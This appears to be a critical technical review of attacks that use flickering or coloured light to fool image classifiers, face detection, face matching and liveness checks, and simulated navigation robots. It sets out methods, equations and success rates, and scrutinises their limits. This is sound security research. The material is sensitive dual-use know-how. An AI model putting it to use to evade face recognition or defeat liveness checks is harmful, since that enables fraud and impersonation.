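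They expect an attacker to use the method in low light or in controlled indoor lighting, where the LEDs can outshine the room. But low light makes the camera expose for longer, which blurs the stripes. The attacker's lamp would shorten the exposure by brightening the scene, although going from 1/60 to 1/750 s this way would take about 12 times as much light. In a camera that merges several exposures into one picture, the stripe equation applies to each exposure separately. The short exposures would keep the stripes, the long ones would blur them, and the result would depend on the camera's software.

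### Computing the signal

The attacker needs two photographs of the object, one under room light alone and one with the LEDs also fully on. A computer undoes the curve that cameras apply to brightness values, then subtracts the first photograph from the second to get $I_{\mathrm{sig}}$. The stripe equation can then predict what the phone would record under any signal, so the search can run entirely on a computer.

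The signal is a list of brightness values for each colour, one value per effective row. Changing the light faster than that would gain nothing. The list lasts as long as the camera takes to capture one picture, and then it repeats. The search looks for the signal $f$ that solves

$$\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{C,T,\delta}\Big[J\big(M(C(I)),\,k\big)\Big], \qquad I = T(I_{\mathrm{amb}}) + T(I_{\mathrm{sig}})\; g(y+\delta)$$

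where $M$ is the classifier, $k$ the chosen wrong label and $J$ a loss that shrinks as the classifier becomes surer of $k$. This is expectation over transformation, with three things drawn at random in each step.

The offset $\delta$ is the point in the signal at which the camera happens to start capturing. As with the 90-frame loop in the Pony experiment, the signal is as long as the capture, so starting at a different point only rotates the signal.

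The transformation $T$ represents a change of viewpoint. It rotates the object by any angle, flips it, shifts it and enlarges it by up to 50%. $T$ acts on the two photographs but not on $g$, because the stripes follow the rows of the sensor regardless of how the mug is positioned.

$C$ stands for colour errors, which come from the mismatch between lamp and sensor that Pony and colleagues also had to deal with, and from the phone's own corrections. Modelling these errors exactly would be impractical, so the computer multiplies each colour by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3 and shifts it by a random amount.

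The computer can calculate how a small change in any value of the signal would carry through all these steps and affect the loss. This calculation requires access to the classifier's inner workings, so the attack is white-box.

Sayles and colleagues could vary the ambient light in their random draws by 20% in either direction, but the search found no working signal when the range was much wider. They therefore compute several signals, each for a narrow range of ambient light, and switch between them. They do the same for exposure times. An attacker could attach a light meter to the lamp to choose the signal for the room light, but no instrument in the room can measure the camera's exposure time. Köhler and colleagues propose estimating it from the camera's specifications and the measured light. In roughly 70% of the cases they computed, a wrong estimate still left the stripes within a factor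 of two of the expected width, which may be good enough for blocking a detector. Sayles and colleagues do not report how far the exposure can differ from the planned one before the attack stops producing the chosen label.

### Why only some wrong answers are possible

An attacker who can change every pixel can usually make a classifier output any label. Sayles and colleagues found that with stripes they could not pick the target label at random. They first ran an untargeted attack for a limited number of steps and noted which labels the classifier drifted towards. They dropped near-synonyms, such as "cup" for a coffee mug, and kept the ten labels with the highest confidence. They then ran the targeted attack on these "affinity targets".

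The table summarises their simulations for five objects with seven affinity targets each. The success rate is the share of simulated pictures, across 200 random transformations and every possible offset, that the classifier labelled as the target.

| Object | Easiest target | Middle target | Hardest target | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug | perfume, 99% | menu, 97% | pill bottle, 23% | 84% |
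| Teddy bear | tennis ball, 92% | pencil box, 69% | wooden spoon, 62% | 72% |
| Street sign | monitor, 99% | slot machine, 48% | bubble, 26% | 62% |
| Soccer ball | pinwheel, 96% | vase, 44% | thimble, 10% | 53% |
| Rifle | bow, 76% | tool kit, 57% | space bar, 17% | 51% |

The attack's average success rate across all 35 pairs is 64%, but it failed more often than it succeeded in 12 of them. The average is 79% in the shorter table in the paper's main text, which has three targets per object. Both averages favour the attacker because the targets were labels that the stripes already pushed the classifier towards. Success would presumably be much lower for a label chosen arbitrarily from the classifier's 1,000.

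Similarity in meaning between an object and a target label is a poor predictor of whether the attack will succeed. The stripes caused the rifle to be classified as binoculars in only 35% of pictures, although the two objects often appear in similar settings, but caused a street sign to be classified as a park bench in 99%. Sayles and colleagues attribute the limited choice of targets to the kind of pattern that light can make, which consists of translucent bands of a single colour each. The object's outline remains visible through the bands, so the target has to be a label that the classifier will assign to that outline with horizontal bands of colour added.

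The restriction matters most to an attacker who needs a particular outcome, such as having a sign read as a specific other sign. An attacker who wants to hide a rifle from a classifier can accept any wrong label, so the rates in the table are a lower limit for this attacker.

### Results with a real camera

The physical tests used ResNet-101, a standard image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. Before each attack, Sayles and colleagues photographed the object without the flicker, at the same exposure and in similar light and positions. The classifier recognised it every time, with an average confidence of 68%.

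With the camera at varying angles and distances, the classifier labeled the mug "perfume" in 84% of 167 pictures taken with an exposure of 1/2000 s and in 72% of 194 pictures taken at 1/750 s. The attack used a different light signal for each exposure time. The figure caption gives 86% instead of 84%, and the conference version by Sayles and colleagues has the same discrepancy. The classifier gave another object the intended label, "whistle", 79% of the time.

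The 94% quoted earlier comes from a separate test of exposure times, so it does not contradict the 72% at 1/750 s. The most likely reason for the gap is that the camera's position varied more in the later test. The lower figures are more relevant to a camera whose position is not controlled. However, they come from a single classifier and a few objects, and several hundred pictures of one mug are little evidence of how well the attack would work on other objects.

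Unlike the Pony experiment, this one does not depend much on a comparison with random flicker, because random stripes might well make a classifier mislabel a mug but would be unlikely to make it choose "perfume" 84% of the time. The paper does not report how often random stripes cause any error at all, so it is unclear how much the computed signal helps an attacker who would accept any wrong label.

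The LEDs were also bright compared with the room lighting. In the simulations, which Sayles and colleagues matched to their physical set-up, the average pixel value was 85 out of 255 under ambient light and 160 with the LEDs fully on. After correcting for the camera's brightness curve, that is about four times as much light, so the LEDs alone supplied roughly three times as much as the room lighting. In the physical tests, the attack succeeded less often as the LEDs' share of the light fell. The size of the object in the image mattered less. In simulation, the attack held up until the object filled only about a tenth of the image, and by then the classifier's confidence on the clean image had also dropped to 51%.

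Köhler and colleagues describe this set-up as a single object in an enclosed space where the attacker controls the light. Other researchers have since used flickering LEDs to put stripes on faces, for example in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). Similar stripes can fall on road signs.

### The home bulb as a scenario

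Sayles and colleagues imagine an attacker who takes over an LED bulb in a home to evade a smart camera, or the face recognition on a doorbell or laptop. They did not test this attack. In their experiments, they drove LEDs directly with a programmable chip, which set a new brightness every 120 microseconds.

The smart bulb that Noever measured responds to ordinary commands roughly 4,000 times too slowly for this. The delay comes from the bulb's firmware. LEDs themselves respond very fast, and some dimmable LED products already switch on and off 400 to 2,000 times a second to reduce their brightness. An intruder who replaced the firmware might be able to control that switching, but this would be a much deeper intrusion than sending commands. No one has yet tested whether any household bulb's circuits could then reproduce a computed signal.

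### Whether people can see it

Sayles and colleagues do not limit the strength of the flicker because they assume that nobody can see it, but they do not report testing this with observers.

A light that flickers fast enough looks steady to someone who keeps their eyes still. *Flicker* (Miller, Leon and colleagues, 2023), a review of research on how people respond to modulated light, puts the threshold between 50 and 90 Hz. It is higher for brighter light and for light seen from the corner of the eye. At 10 to 15 Hz, well below this threshold, an average observer notices changes in brightness of less than 1%.

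The attack changes the lamp's brightness more than 8,000 times a second, far above this limit. However, the whole signal repeats only once per picture, about every 31 milliseconds. That is 32 times a second, well below the limit. If the first half of the signal contains more light than the second half, the lamp flickers at 32 Hz. The search does not prevent this, and the swings can be large. With LEDs three times as bright as the room light, the total light can vary between one and four times the room light, a modulation of 60%. How much of that falls at 32 Hz depends on the computed signal, so some signals may look steady and others may visibly flicker. Visible flicker could reveal the attack, and flicker at such frequencies can also trigger seizures in susceptible people. For this reason, a guideline from the engineering association IEEE limits modulation below 90 Hz to 5%.

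Because the camera sweeps the scene from top to bottom, a pattern that repeats $n$ times down the picture needs a light that flickers at about $33n$ Hz. The 60 bands available at 1/2000 s can form about 30 light-dark pairs, so most of the useful flicker lies between 33 and 1,000 Hz. Only patterns that repeat once or twice need a flicker rate clearly below the limit at which a person looking steadily stops seeing flicker. The attacker could leave out these patterns and still have many finer ones.

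Flicker above the limit can still be visible when an object or the eye moves. A person may see an object moving through the light in a series of separate positions, called the stroboscopic effect. Miller and colleagues give its range as about 80 to 2,000 Hz. In one experiment they review, more than 60% of participants noticed it at 1,600 Hz when someone waved a white rod under fully modulated light. When the eye jumps quickly across a small light or a sharp edge, the person may see a trail of repeated images, called the phantom array. This effect is strongest around 600 Hz, but in a dark room one observer could detect it at 11,000 Hz. The flicker frequencies that produce useful stripes for the attack therefore fall almost entirely within the range where people can notice at least one of these effects.

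People can see flicker at much higher frequencies when the light contains sharp edges. In *Humans perceive flicker artifacts at 500 Hz* (Davis, Hsieh and Lee, 2015), ten people viewed projected light that alternated between bright and dark. When the whole area changed together, the flicker disappeared near 65 Hz. When one half was bright while the other was dark, and the two kept swapping, everyone still saw artefacts above 200 Hz and the median viewer saw them up to about 500 Hz. *Anomalous contrast as an adaptive violation of the Talbot-Plateau law* similarly reports that people could tell flickering outlined letters from steady ones at up to 250 Hz, although small solid squares looked steady at just under 50 Hz.

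Neither experiment reproduces the attack, in which one lamp brightens and dims a whole scene at once. Miller and colleagues also note that viewers in the Davis experiment could move their eyes freely, so it probably measured the phantom array rather than ordinary flicker. This hardly makes the experiment less relevant to the attack, since people in a room move their eyes too. The review *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* describes how the lit contours of a scene can form a phantom array at frequencies above 90 Hz, and notes that people with migraine find it particularly unpleasant. Papers on stripe attacks tend to ignore these findings. For example, *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) takes the human limit to be about 70 Hz and concludes that the victim will notice nothing.

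A long exposure makes it harder both to produce the stripes and to hide the flicker from people. At 1/250 s, the camera blurs away most flicker above 250 Hz, and a person with a steady gaze may see flicker below about 90 Hz, so a pattern between those limits can repeat only three to seven times. At 1/100 s, almost no usable frequencies remain, because the camera reduces any flicker above 100 Hz to about a fifth of its contrast or less, and any flicker it records at full strength is slow enough for people to see.

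Lighting standards limit flicker but still allow some visible flicker. On one common measure of the stroboscopic effect, a value of 1 means that an average observer detects the effect half the time. The European Union allows up to 0.4 for most indoor lamps, while the American industry association NEMA recommends a maximum of 1.6, at which many people would notice the effect. The IEEE guideline permits 48% modulation at 600 Hz, the frequency at which the phantom array is strongest, and Miller and colleagues criticise it as too lenient at high frequencies. These limits apply to lamps as sold, so they would not prevent stronger flicker from a bulb running an attacker's firmware.

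People who notice an effect also won't necessarily suspect an attack. In the experiments with the waving rod, many people who noticed the stroboscopic effect still found the light acceptable. Someone who noticed it at home could reasonably blame a cheap lamp.

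## Room light and coloured light against face recognition

The classifier that labelled a mug "perfume" was a single model, so the stripes had to change only one output. A face recognition system, such as one that unlocks a phone or an office door, runs several checks in sequence. An attacker who wants to be let in must pass all of them, but someone who only wants to go unrecognised can succeed by making one fail.

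### Four decisions in a row

A detector searches the picture for a face and marks the eyes, nose and mouth. Software then rotates and scales the face to put these points in standard positions. A live-face check, also called anti-spoofing or presentation attack detection, decides whether the camera is looking at a living person or at a photograph, a screen or a mask. A quality check rejects faces that are too dark, too blurred or turned too far away. The remaining faces go to the matcher, a neural network that converts a face into a list of numbers called a feature vector. The network is trained to produce vectors that are close together for pictures of the same person and far apart for pictures of different people.

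When a user enrols, the system stores the vector of their picture $U$. Later it compares a new picture $X$ with the stored one and accepts the person if

$$d\big(f(X), f(U)\big) \le \delta$$

where $f$ is the matcher, $d$ the distance between two vectors and $\delta$ a threshold. A higher threshold admits more strangers, and a lower one turns away more legitimate users.

Each stage sees only what the earlier stages let through, so the chance of being admitted is a product:

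$$P(\text{admitted}) = P(\text{found})\,P(\text{live}\mid\text{found})\,P(\text{good}\mid\text{found, live})\,P(\text{match}\mid\text{found, live, good})$$

An attack cannot get through the whole system more often than it gets through the hardest stage, so a success rate measured on the matcher alone is at best an upper limit for a system that also checks for a live face.

Researchers have been shining light on faces to attack face recognition since at least 2018. A survey of optical attacks by Fang and colleagues describes the use of infrared LEDs, which are visible to cameras but not to people. An infrared filter defeats this attack. The survey also describes a 2019 attack that alternates two visible patterns on the face so quickly that a viewer sees only their blend. *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) describes projecting a computed pattern onto the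 attacker's own face, which was tested with 50 people on two open-source systems and a commercial one. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) lists a successor, ProjAttacker, that projects a whole mask of light.

All of these need a device aimed at a particular face. The next two experiments use simpler tools, a room lamp and a coloured bulb, to attack different stages of face recognition.

### Stripes that hide a face

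In *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, Fang and colleagues switched an 18-watt LED lamp fully on and off at high speed, a scheme called on-off keying. A phone with a rolling shutter recorded the flicker as alternating bright and dark bands across the face. If $T$ is the length of one on-off cycle, $D$ the share of the cycle for which the lamp is on and $t_d$ the delay between neighbouring rows, the widths of the bands in rows are

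$$b_{\text{bright}} = \frac{T D}{t_d}, \qquad b_{\text{dark}} = \frac{T(1-D)}{t_d}$$

Slower flicker gives wider bands, and less ambient light makes the dark bands darker. A row exposed while the lamp is off still collects the ambient light $a$, so its brightness is $a/(a+\ell)$ of a fully lit row's, where $\ell$ is the lamp's light. The row is black if the lamp is the only light, and half as bright as a fully lit row if the ambient light equals the lamp's.

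To stop a detector from finding the face, Fang and colleagues used bands wide enough to hide a third or a quarter of the area around the eyes, nose and mouth. Hiding the whole area would require keeping the lamp off so long that people would see it flicker.

A computer chose the bands beforehand. It drew bands of varying width, spacing and tilt over a picture of a face, ran the detector on each result, and kept the combinations that made the detector fail. Fang and colleagues call this a greedy search, although their pseudocode steps through the combinations in nested loops, which is closer to trying them one by one. With only three numbers to choose, this is practical even in a black-box attack. However, an attacker cannot change the tilt with a lamp, because the bands follow the rows of the camera's sensor. In the experiment, the researchers rotated the camera instead.

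They tested the bands on three detectors. Dlib is an older program that looks for characteristic patterns of edges, while MTCNN and RetinaFace are neural networks. All three found every face under steady light. At the most effective flicker rate, Dlib missed 97.67% of the faces (293 of 300) and the two networks missed all of them. Each figure comes from 300 photographs, 100 of each of three volunteers aged 20 to 22. Changing the flicker rate within the tested range made little difference, and Dlib's lowest miss rate was just under 93%.

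The test used three hundred photographs of three people, so it is better evidence about the lamp and the camera than about how the attack works across different faces. The conditions also favoured the attack. The phone's exposure time was 1/4000 s, half the shortest exposure quoted for the mug experiment, with the sensor's sensitivity turned up to compensate. Across the two face attacks, the lamp flickered between about 500 and 1,700 times a second, so each row collected light for less than half a cycle and the bands stayed distinct. With an exposure of 1/250 s in the same room, each row would collect light over two to seven cycles, and the brightest and darkest rows would differ from their average by a fifth at most, even with no other light. Indoor exposures are often longer still, so a system that sets its own exposure might never record the distinct bands on which the result depends.

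Fang and colleagues took the main set of photographs 18 centimetres from the face and also tried 23 and 28 centimetres, which they associate with unlocking a computer and with door access. Dlib's failure rate fell from 97.67% at 18 centimetres to 92.67% at 28, while the other two detectors failed every time at all three distances. The sample used for these rates is unclear. The paper describes 30 flicker photographs at each distance, but no whole number of failures out of 30 gives the 95.67% it reports for 23 centimetres.

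The bands stay the same width in the picture at any distance, but the face gets smaller as the person steps back. If one band covers a quarter of the facial features at 18 centimetres, it would cover all of them at about 70. A face inside a bright band would then look nearly normal. The attacker could narrow the bands by flickering the light faster, but the exposure time would have to be short enough to keep them separate. The method therefore suits a phone held up to the face much better than a surveillance camera several metres away, where an attacker would have the most reason to stay undetected.

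Fang and colleagues assume that people cannot see flicker above 200 Hz and report no test with observers. However, their flicker rates are in the range where the stroboscopic effect and the phantom array can be visible.

### Stripes that make two people match

Faster flicker makes the bands too thin to hide a face from the detector. Instead, they add false contours, which the matcher encodes in the face's feature vector along with the real features. If the same contours lie across two different faces, their feature vectors move closer together. The search for suitable bands works as before, except that it now uses the distance between the two vectors. This is more information than an attacker could get from a door lock, which shows only whether it opened.

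Dlib's matcher, FaceNet and ArcFace accepted pictures of different people as the same person every time at the more effective of two flicker rates. Results at the other rate varied by model.

| Stage | Model | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Dlib | 92.77% | 97.67% | 300 photographs at each of six flicker rates |
| Detection | MTCNN | 100% | 100% | the same |
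| Detection | RetinaFace | 100% | 100% | the same |
| Matching | Dlib | 89% | 100% | pairs drawn from 30 photographs at each of two flicker rates |
| Matching | FaceNet | 100% | 100% | the same |
| Matching | ArcFace | 69.33% | 100% | the same |

Three people with ten photographs each give 300 pairs of photographs showing different people, and the matching percentages fit that total. For example, 69.33% is 208 of 300 pairs. The pairs are far from independent, because they come from only three pairs of people. On ordinary photographs of the same volunteers, none of the three matchers made a mistake.

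The more serious qualification concerns the stored picture. The condition that Fang and colleagues test is

$$d\big(f(X_{\text{striped}}), f(U_{\text{striped}})\big) \le \delta$$

with bands on both faces. For this to describe a break-in, the legitimate user must have enrolled under the flickering lamp. The paper states the assumption openly: the attacker controls or installs the lamp at the time when the system takes in the user's face. It does not report a test with a user who enrolled under ordinary light, which is the situation an intruder would normally face.

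There is little reason to expect the attack to work in that situation. The two vectors move closer together because both pictures contain the same false contours. If only the intruder's picture contains them, the contours could just as well move its vector further from the stored one. The experiment shows that shared bands can outweigh the differences between two faces, at least for these three faces and at close range.

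Even an attacker who controls the lamp at enrolment may lose the striped picture the attack depends on. The user will come back under ordinary light, and the system will compare their unstriped face with the striped picture. If it rejects them, someone will probably enrol them again, perhaps in another room, and replace that picture. Fang and colleagues give no figures for comparing unstriped faces with striped ones either. If a system takes its reference picture from a passport, the attacker has no enrolment lamp to control.

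*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* relies on the same access to enrolment and calls its attack a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone plants in a system and triggers later. The attacker installs modulated LEDs where the victim will register, for example in an office, and later stands under similar light to impersonate the victim. The bands are coloured because the first layers of the networks the researchers inspected respond mainly to edges and colours. An evolutionary search picks the bands by repeatedly varying the most successful settings.

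The study considers two kinds of system. In one, the operator retrains the network whenever a new person registers, so the network can learn to associate the bands with the victim. In the other, the network never changes and only the stored face carries the bands. Success reached 88% in simulation but no more than 40% with real lamps and two phones, even though the attacker had up to three attempts. If the attempts were independent, 40% in three tries would mean about 16% per try. This is far below the other study's 100%, although the two studies used different models, lamps and people. The larger gap in the backdoor study is between its simulation and its test with real lamps, and the same kind of gap appeared when other researchers moved the false heartbeat from video files to an LED.

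Fang and colleagues tested detectors and matchers as separate models, so neither of their attacks had to pass a live-face or quality check. The missing checks hardly matter for hiding a face, since the system stops as soon as the detector finds nothing. They matter a great deal for impersonation, because a quality check is meant to reject pictures like a face crossed by dark bands.

### A printed face under a coloured bulb

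*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) builds on a much older trick, holding up a printed photograph of the victim. The matcher accepts the photograph because it shows the right face, but the live-face check is meant to reject it. The paper's attack, AdvColor, lights the print with a coloured bulb so that the check classifies it as a living person.

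The stripes therefore have to change how the face appears to the matcher, whereas the coloured light has to change the result of the live-face check without affecting the identity match. This is plausible because a matcher has to recognise a person in daylight and under a yellow lamp, so its training pushes it to ignore colour casts, while a live-face check may rely on small differences in colour between ink and skin.

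AdvColor simulates the bulb with a colour filter that has three adjustable numbers, the same number of settings as a colour bulb. This simplification suits a flat print, because even light brightens every point on the sheet by the same factor within each colour channel. It would be less accurate for a living face, because the nose and cheeks would catch the light unevenly.

The attacker searches for a colour using only the system's decision to accept or reject each picture, with no score to show whether a rejected tint came close. This is workable because a tint has only three numbers. Dividing each into ten levels gives 1,000 tints, while a colour picture of 112 by 112 pixels, a common size for face matchers, has 37,632 separate values.

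Query counts in the paper are as low as 34 and 76 and as high as 24,315. Even 34 rejected faces would be too many for a phone that requires a passcode after a few failures, so an attacker would do better to search on a copy of the system and use only the finished colour on the target. Tens of thousands of queries are practical only on software that the attacker can run undisturbed.

Replacing the filter with a lamp brings back the usual problems of colour mismatch and white balance. But the light is steady, so the attack needs no timing, and the attacker can keep the print and the lamp in place for as long as the system captures images.

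Cao and colleagues tested the result with a real lamp, printed photographs and an iPhone. The lit prints passed the live-face check more than 96% of the time. The paper reports an "overall" success rate of 88% against the whole recognition system, but that is a percentage of only the pictures that had passed the earlier checks. If 96% of the prints pass the live-face check and 88% of those go on to match, about 84% of all prints are accepted. The difference is small here because nearly all the prints passed the live-face check.

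AdvColor passed two commercial live-face checks only 10.6% and 3.2% of the time. The attack must also fool the face matcher, so its overall success could not exceed those rates even if the matcher accepted every print that passed the check. The 96% figure therefore reflects a weak live-face check, and the commercial figures are a better guide to how the attack would perform against a deployed product.

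These success rates are not negligible, though. At 10.6% per attempt, at least one of six independent attempts would succeed about half the time. Repeated attempts with the same print under the same lamp are hardly independent, but a fraudster who can try photographs of many different victims comes closer to independent attempts. Even a 3.2% success rate could be expensive for a company that verifies large numbers of customers remotely.

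### What practitioners fear

Most researchers who study adversarial examples favour changes that nobody can see. Cao and colleagues suspected that people who defend real systems have a different view, and asked industry practitioners to assess the threat from several kinds of attack on face recognition, including AdvColor. The practitioners considered conspicuous but easy attacks more dangerous to commercial systems than carefully hidden ones.

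Their priority makes sense for many of these systems. When someone opens a bank account from home or tries to unlock a stolen phone, only the software is watching, so making the attack invisible to people takes effort and gains nothing. Many more people could try an attack with a print and a colour bulb than could compute a pixel pattern or build an LED modulator. At a border gate with a guard beside it, the opposite priority could well make sense.

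The survey is small, and its size is uncertain because the text gives 40 respondents while the table adds up to 50. The people who ran it had also invented one of the attacks it covered, and three of the seven authors worked at the company Ping An Technology. The answers are informed opinions about which attacks are likely, and they do not show how often fraudsters use any of them. They also do not establish how dangerous AdvColor is, since an attack can be accessible and still usually fail.

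### Live-face checks in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of AdvColor, or of any other lamp that only changes colour, against the live-face checks of the past two years. Some of these checks use evidence that a coloured lamp would leave largely intact. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) uses a vision-language model that runs small image-analysis programs on a face before classifying it. One program computes local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours and so describe the texture of skin or paper. Another detects regularly repeating patterns, such as the moiré that appears when a camera films a screen. In one published example, the model recognised a mask from its texture and its flat, unnatural shape, even though the search for repeating patterns found little.

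If a lamp multiplies a whole colour channel by one factor, the brighter of two neighbouring pixels stays brighter, and a repeating pattern keeps its spacing. An even tint should therefore do little to these two measurements, unless it pushes a channel to its maximum or leaves it too dark to read. The vision-language model also judges the picture directly, and a tint could still mislead that judgement.

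The closest recent experiment puts a second face into the picture. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, revived Pepper's ghost, a stage illusion of the nineteenth century in which an angled sheet of glass reflects a hidden, brightly lit figure towards the audience. They laid a tablet showing the victim's face flat on a table and set a pane of glass at about 45 degrees between the camera and the attacker. The camera records a mixture:

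$$I_{\text{captured}} = (1-R)\, I_{\text{attacker}} + R\, I_{\text{ghost}}$$

where $R$ is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9% for their pane. Their formulas give 5% for a single glass surface, so the 9% presumably includes the reflection from the back of the pane.

At that share, a tablet with a luminance of 1,000 candelas per square metre produces a reflection of about 90. A face in an ordinary lit room has perhaps 30 to 60, so the reflection can show over it indoors, but daylight would wash it out. The attacker adjusts the tablet's brightness until the victim's features are strong enough for a match but the picture still has the texture of a real face. The attacker does not need to compute a pattern or have access to the model. The tablet could also play a video, which might satisfy a system that requires the person to blink or move, whereas AdvColor's print cannot.

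Fitzsimmons and Czajka report that their attack had high success against five open-source matchers and also evaded three live-face checks and software that looks for digitally blended faces. They used 8,482 video frames covering 100 identities. A laptop screen showed the attacker's face, so no living person took part. The researchers argue that this would not change their conclusions because the live-face checks wrongly rejected fewer than 6.67% of the faces shown without a ghost.

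A live-face check should reject a photograph of a face on a laptop screen, but these checks accepted more than 93% of such photographs as real people even without the ghost. The experiment is good evidence that a reflection can make a matcher confuse two people, but because the checks already accepted a bare screen, it is a poor test of whether the reflection can deceive a working check. The researchers had trained two of the three checks themselves, on collections that included screen replays, and the third came from an open-source package. None was a commercial product like those that mostly resisted AdvColor.

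Some face recognition systems use near-infrared cameras instead of colour ones. These cameras filter out most visible light, and *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models* (2025) gives this as a reason why attacks designed for colour cameras transfer poorly to them. White and coloured LEDs emit hardly any near-infrared, so the stripes and the tint would reach such a camera only weakly.

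Other systems measure the shape of the face by projecting a known pattern onto it and observing how the pattern bends, and a sheet of paper stays flat under any colour of light. *Face De-Identification* (2026) describes attacks on this kind of system that alter the projected pattern or lay additional light over it. These attacks require a projector matched to the sensor, and a household bulb cannot do the same job. Fitzsimmons and Czajka did not test their reflection on such hardware.

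## Household lights against a navigating robot

A robot crossing a house makes hundreds of decisions, whereas a face recognition system, or a captioning model of the kind that *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* targets with patches of light, makes one per picture. Each of the robot's movements also changes what its cameras record next. One wrong turn may do no harm, because the robot can turn back, but repeated errors can take it to the wrong room.

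In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues tried to cause such errors by changing the brightness of a light or switching it on and off. Their robots followed written instructions such as "find a mug", a task called vision-and-language navigation (VLN). All the tests took place in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors. The attacker controlled one light that set the brightness of the whole scene, but could not change its colour or direction.

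### The models and their tasks

In *SPOC*, Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023) trained a model to imitate a planning program that knows the layout of a house and takes the shortest path. The training data came from about 200,000 computer-generated houses. SPOC receives only the instruction and the pictures from two cameras. At each step it picks one of 20 actions, such as moving 20 centimetres or rotating 6 degrees. In *FLaRe*, Hu, Hendrix and colleagues (2024) trained the SPOC model further by trial and error, rewarding it for completing the task.

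Li and colleagues used the published versions of both models on three tasks: finding an object, fetching one (finding it and picking it up), and visiting every room. Without an attack, SPOC's published success rates on these tasks are 55.0%, 14.0% and 40.5%, and FLaRe's are 85.0%, 66.9% and 70.4%.

### One brightness for the whole episode

In the static attack, the attacker searches for one harmful brightness for each episode, meaning one attempt at one instruction from a fixed starting point. The computer first runs the episode under ordinary light, and drops it if the robot fails. Otherwise, each round of the search runs the episode twice, once slightly brighter and once slightly darker than the current setting. If the robot fails in either run, the attack has succeeded and the search stops. If it succeeds in both, the computer scores the two paths and moves the brightness towards the more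 harmful setting, with an occasional step the other way so that the search does not get stuck. The score is

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\,\lVert p_t - G \rVert$$

where $p_t$ is the robot's position at step $t$, $G$ the position of the goal and $T$ the number of steps. The weight $t/T$ rises to 1 at the last step, because a robot can correct an early detour but not a late one. Since the formula adds up the distances without averaging them, it also favours a brightness that makes the robot wander for longer. It needs a single goal position, and the paper does not explain what serves as one when the task is to visit every room.

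The weighting makes little difference. For FLaRe, a version with equal weights scored 2.8 to 4.4 percentage points lower on the three tasks, and a version that used only the final distance scored 0.6 to 2.1 points lower.

### Switching the light at chosen moments

The dynamic attack uses the brightness from the static search as its "on" level and switches between that and off. At each step, the computer asks the model for its next action twice, once under the current light and once with the light switched. It then works out the angle $\beta$ between the robot's heading and the direction of the goal after each action, and switches the light if

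$$\beta_{t+1}^{\text{switched}} > \beta_{t+1}^{\text{current}}$$

Looking one step ahead takes much less computation than running the whole episode to test every possible switch. But it ignores later steps, and a robot that turns away from the goal may only be going around a wall.

### Results in the simulator

The attack success rate here is the share of episodes that the robot completed without an attack but failed with one. Li and colleagues compared their attack with a random brightness, drawn once per episode, and with a texture attack, which repeatedly changes the pattern on the walls but not the light. Every attack in the table that includes switches builds on the static attack. "Random moments" has as many switches as the unlimited dynamic attack, but at arbitrary times.

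| Attack | SPOC, find object | SPOC, fetch | SPOC, visit rooms | FLaRe, find object | FLaRe, fetch | FLaRe, visit rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random brightness | 23.23% | 75.00% | 23.75% | 12.20% | 17.27% | 15.08% |
| Wall textures | 54.90% | 87.50% | 50.62% | 37.57% | 53.98% | 45.53% |
| Static | 60.38% | 100% | 52.44% | 47.27% | 68.81% | 57.48% |
| One switch | 63.21% | 100% | 60.98% | 48.48% | 84.40% | 68.50% |
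| Two switches | 63.21% | 100% | 62.20% | 47.27% | 84.40% | 70.08% |
| Three switches | 65.09% | 100% | 63.41% | 47.88% | 89.91% | 70.08% |
| Random moments | 85.85% | 100% | 69.51% | 47.88% | 74.31% | 70.08% |
| Unlimited switches | 96.23% | 100% | 70.73% | 52.73% | 93.58% | 74.80% |

The 96.23% figure for SPOC's object search depends on unlimited switching, which adds 36 points to the static attack. Up to three switches add at most 5. Li and colleagues present the attack as a test of everyday lighting, but that description fits a few switches better than a light that may flip at any step of an episode averaging 234 steps. Anyone at home would notice such a light.

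The 100% figure for SPOC's fetch task is probably based on only about two dozen successes, because SPOC completes that task in just 14% of episodes without an attack.

### What the attacker needs

Although the attack is black-box, it needs a lot of information about the robot and the house. The static search needs the goal's position, the robot's position at every step and the ability to repeat an episode from the same start. The dynamic attack also needs the robot's heading and a way to test what the robot would do under a light that is currently off. A simulator provides all of this. In a real home, the attacker would need a copy of the model, which is easy to get for SPOC and FLaRe, and a simulation of the house accurate enough for the copy to move as the real robot does. A switching sequence computed in advance would no longer match the real robot's movements as soon as the robot took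 a different step.

Li and colleagues did not test a physical robot. They could have, since the developers of both models had run them on real robots without retraining. FLaRe found the requested object in 94.4% of its real-world searches. A physical test would have included the camera's automatic exposure, which the paper does not mention simulating.

### Would the robots have failed anyway?

Ehsani and colleagues have SPOC sample each action from a probability distribution, and they alter its camera images during testing as well as training. SPOC can therefore complete an episode on one run and fail it on the next, with no change in the light. Measuring how often this happens requires rerunning the same episodes under unchanged light, and Li and colleagues report no such control.

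The paper's percentages suggest that the robot often behaves differently when the same episodes are repeated under ordinary light. For SPOC's object search, 23.23% fits 23 failures in 99 episodes, 54.90% fits 56 in 102, and 60.38% fits 64 in 106. The denominator is the number of episodes that SPOC completed without an attack. The model and the 200 test episodes were the same each time, so a robot that always behaved identically would give the same denominator for every attack, but no single number up to 200 fits all three percentages. Nine variants of the static attack imply denominators from about 99 to 106, and FLaRe's figures vary similarly. The paper doesn't print these counts, so they are inferred from rounded percentages, but they fit its procedure, which repeats the run under ordinary light before every attack.

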